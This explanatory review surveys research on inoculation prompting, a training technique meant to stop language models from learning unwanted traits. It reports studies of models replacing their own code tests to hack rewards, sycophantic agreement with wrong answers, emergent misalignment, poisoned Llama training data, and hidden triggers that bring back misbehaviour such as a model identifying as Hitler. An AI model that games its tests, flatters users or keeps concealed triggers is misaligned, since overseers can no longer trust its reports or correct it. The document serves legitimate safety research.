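Wichers and colleagues added sentences such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" to the training prompts and left them out of the test. Accuracy on the reversed reviews was much higher than after ordinary training, and also higher than before any training. The best sentence recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious link. (Wichers and colleagues plot these accuracies without giving exact figures.) Sentences that described the link worked better than instructions to give such reviews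 higher scores, and sentences about food or shoe size did much worse.

Most remedies for spurious features need examples in which the spurious feature and the true one predict different labels, and these training reviews included none. The model could presumably already judge a review's tone, so the added instruction only had to keep the shortcut from replacing that ability. The model still learned the shortcut. When the researchers included the instruction at test time, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than a model trained without the instruction.

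The instruction also has to describe the behaviour it is meant to reduce. In another experiment, a small model learned to agree with users because the user's answer to a mathematics problem was always correct in its training conversations. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced its agreement with wrong answers. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise, but the model still agreed with wrong answers.

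### Choosing between two traits

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish afterwards but still often wrote in capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, the model wrote in Spanish but not in capitals. Every training answer had both traits, so the added instruction determined which one the model kept.

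The method also worked on traits that the examples only implied. Models trained to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues produced this effect with three data sets, including one that contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training substantially reduced the effect in all three, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the errors did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects ill intent in the examples. The instruction would then account for that intent, so less of it would be attributed to a change in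 the model's general character.

They also trained a model to write in capitals when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training. An instruction therefore seems to work because the model already connects it with the trait.

### How much is left to learn

Wichers and colleagues describe the effect with a simple equation:

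change in trait = k × (level in the training answers − level the instruction already produces)

The left side is the change the model shows without the instruction, and k is the share of the learning that carries over to prompts without it. Suppose a model scores 10 out of 100 for flattery and the training answers score 80. Ordinary training raises the model's score by 70. If k is 1 and the instruction alone raises the score to 70, inoculated training adds 10, and the model ends at 20 without the instruction. If the instruction raises the score to 90 instead, the change is −10, and the model ends at 0.

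In experiments with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 across 32 combinations of traits and training conditions. Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to inoculate better. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other experiments. Developers can therefore compare instructions before training, although they could easily choose the wrong one where the correlation is weaker.

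The equation also predicts that if the instruction produces a wanted trait along with the unwanted one, the model learns less of both. An instruction to be brief prevented the model from learning brevity and barely reduced how much playfulness it learned. But an instruction to be playful prevented it from learning both playfulness and empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

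### Taking a concept out of the reward

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat inoculation as one of several ways to explain away part of a reward. They start from the formula behind the earlier example of agreement with false beliefs, in which the reward "tilts" the starting policy:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / c)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π₀ is the starting policy, π* is the trained policy, r is the reward, c is the weight on the KL penalty, and ∝ means "proportional to".

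They then treat the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts, such as helpfulness or flattery. Taking logarithms gives

log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (s₁ + s₂ + …) / c + constant

where sᵢ is the log of the score that a classifier for concept i would give. Suppose c is 1 and an answer earns 1 point for correctness and 1 for flattery. Training then has to raise its log-probability by 2 compared with an answer that has neither. If something else already supplies the point for flattery, only the point for correctness remains to learn. Bhalla and colleagues consider four ways to supply or remove it:

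- An inoculation prompt makes answers with the concept more likely during training.
- Activation steering has the same purpose but changes the network's internal state, pushing it in a direction that represents the concept.
- Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of the concept's score from the reward.
- Data filtering removes or downweights the examples, or single tokens, whose preference the concept explains.

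To test these methods, they poisoned the training data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They rewrote the example answers for 5% of prompts to show an unwanted trait, and for 5% of the prompts used in preference training they made new pairs in which the preferred answer had the trait. The five traits were cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. The model learned all five, and the methods substantially reduced them. Filtering single tokens was less reliable than the other methods for broad traits, which aren't tied to particular words.

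Preference data with faults that nobody had planted was harder to deal with. Models trained on Dolci, a public data set, learned to comply with harmful requests. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement and often none at all, so Bhalla and colleagues dropped it from this comparison. Steering the preferred answers towards refusal also worked poorly, perhaps because the model learned to counteract it, but steering the rejected answers worked better.

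Summing the scores relies on the concepts being statistically independent, which they often aren't. When the researchers targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds usually declined too. They also targeted four behaviours that appeared only with certain prompts, including sycophantic answers about physics. Among these, only the reduction in made-up links was statistically significant.

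### How far the comparison with blocking goes

Inoculation resembles Kamin's blocking experiments, in which rats that already feared a noise learned little about a light added to it. The instruction corresponds to the noise, and the ordinary context of a conversation, which is present with or without the instruction, corresponds to the light. The model learns little association between that context and the bad behaviour because the instruction already predicts the behaviour. The experiment with Alice and Bob also has Kamin's two phases, since the model learned what each name meant before the names appeared with the new training examples. The bracketed term in Wichers and colleagues' equation has the form of a prediction error.

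This is only an analogy. The equation describes the result of a whole training run, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule describes a single trial. An instruction's effect also depends on its meaning, not just its past pairings. Blocking also can't explain why some instructions worked in the coding experiment, because none of them produced any hacking before training, so they had no earlier strength to block anything.

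The model may have learned to hack only when the instruction was present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization and argue that any fixed training prompt can cause it. In conditioning terms, it looks more like overshadowing, because a new and noticeable cue gets some of the credit without any earlier training.

Riché and Warncke replicated and extended seven experiments from the two original papers, adding irrelevant prompts such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." In most experiments, at least one irrelevant prompt reduced some traits, in a few cases as much as an inoculation prompt. But in the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts increased both traits on new kinds of question. Inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one.

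The researchers then used thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt, so that the model's behaviour could not come to depend on one fixed wording. The wanted trait usually recovered, but the unwanted one often returned too. In the insecure code experiment, the reduction in emergent misalignment disappeared. It is hard to say how much of this loss came from removing the fixed wording and how much from weaker inoculation.

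In both original papers, irrelevant prompts were much less effective, so the meaning of the instruction matters too. Riché and Warncke agree, saying that past results are "not invalid" and that inoculation, when it works well, mainly involves a real effect on the unwanted trait. They could not determine how large the other effect is, and most of their results come from single training runs with fairly small models.

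### Partial protection in reinforcement learning

The original experiments trained models on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, so an instruction that asks for hacking can lead it to find more hacks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared inoculation with penalties for detected hacks. In their coding experiments, described in *Steering RL Training*, a loophole let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model replace the tests of its own code. The model almost never did this before training, but after 200 training steps without countermeasures, it hacked about 79% of the time.

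With inoculation prompts, some runs ended with little hacking and others with almost complete hacking. The prompt that protected best, which also described the loophole, harmed the model's coding performance the most. Penalties kept hacking near zero whether they were based on a perfect detector or one that was right only 80% of the time. The researchers do not think their results contradict Wichers and colleagues, who had also found large differences between prompts.

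Other results are mixed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports average hacking rates of 23% to 45% after inoculation, depending on the test prompt. Without a countermeasure, the rate reached 49.8% under the training prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), by contrast, two Qwen models hacked almost every time with the inoculation instruction but almost never after it was removed.

Wichers and colleagues' equation suggests one reason for the failures. A policy that discovers a loophole earns the most reward by using it every time, so training favours a hacking rate close to 100%. If an instruction produces hacking in only some attempts, the policy still has a lot more hacking to learn during training.

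Developers have mainly used the method for a different purpose, to stop reward hacking from spreading into broader misbehaviour. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90% in its production training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites Anthropic's risk reports for two later uses, in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. None of this conflicts with Wong and colleagues' results, because a model can keep hacking without becoming misaligned elsewhere. Vili Kohonen, who helped develop inoculation adapters, argues that developers should use inoculation against this kind of unwanted generalisation and not against reward hacking itself.

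### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

An inoculated model may appear free of the unwanted behaviour but still show it in response to a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose training data led them to identify as Hitler. One inoculation prompt asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. Models trained with this prompt never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, or when the researchers deleted "well-known" or "20th-century" from the inoculation prompt. With the full prompt, they identified as Hitler in 90% of answers, and paraphrases that kept its meaning also produced high rates.

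A prompt can bring the behaviour back without asking for it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked unwanted behaviour with a special token and found that prompts negating the inoculation prompt often still produced misaligned answers. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the best predictor of a prompt's effect was how closely it reproduced the network's internal state during inoculated training, ahead of similarity in wording or meaning. Testers who try only obvious paraphrases may therefore miss some triggers.

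*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the triggers by adding clean examples under neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negated versions of the inoculation prompt. These examples work like trials in which a similar cue appears without the outcome. In Africa and Holmes's tests, this method preserved the wanted trait better than plain inoculation. But on their main tasks, 12 to 32% of the model's answers were still misaligned when a user typed the original instruction.

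Africa and Holmes instead use a token that users can't type. They first teach an unchanged model what the token means, using about a thousand matched pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait, much like the edited pairs used to train reward models. The token then serves as the inoculation prompt, and developers remove it before release. With this method, typing an English version of the instruction produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time. For a Qwen model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%.

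The method didn't work on sycophancy or harassment. It also hides the behaviour without deleting it. When the researchers used the models' weights to search for triggers, they recovered much of the trait in two of three models, though the successful prompts were garbled or asked directly for bad advice.

### When no prompt produces the behaviour

Inoculation prompting works poorly if the model refuses the instruction, can't follow it or lacks the skill it requires. Developers also have to know in advance what they want to prevent. The forum post *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes a case where the only effective prompt was based heavily on the one that had generated the training data. Developers with only a rough idea of what might go wrong would not have such a prompt.

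Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights. They train the adapter on examples of the unwanted trait, keep its weights fixed while a second adapter learns from the flawed data, and then discard the first. In one test, the flawed data consisted of French answers in a cipher. Prompting could not prevent the model from learning the cipher, because no instruction could make it use a cipher it had never learned. With the inoculation adapter attached during training, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher.

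Across nine experiments, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits. It left fewer and weaker triggers than prompting did, but it also preserved less of the wanted traits. Two variants preserved more of the wanted traits but left more triggers. The confidence intervals were wide, so it is unclear how much adapters improve on prompting overall.

A training prompt can also describe the person giving the reward. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a model to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. The reward partly favoured agreement, and each training prompt stated how strongly the evaluator could be swayed. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without such descriptions. The figure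 was 47.6% when the descriptions were shuffled, so the extra text alone did not help. But the method worked in only six of nine runs, and in the other three the model stayed about as sycophantic as before.
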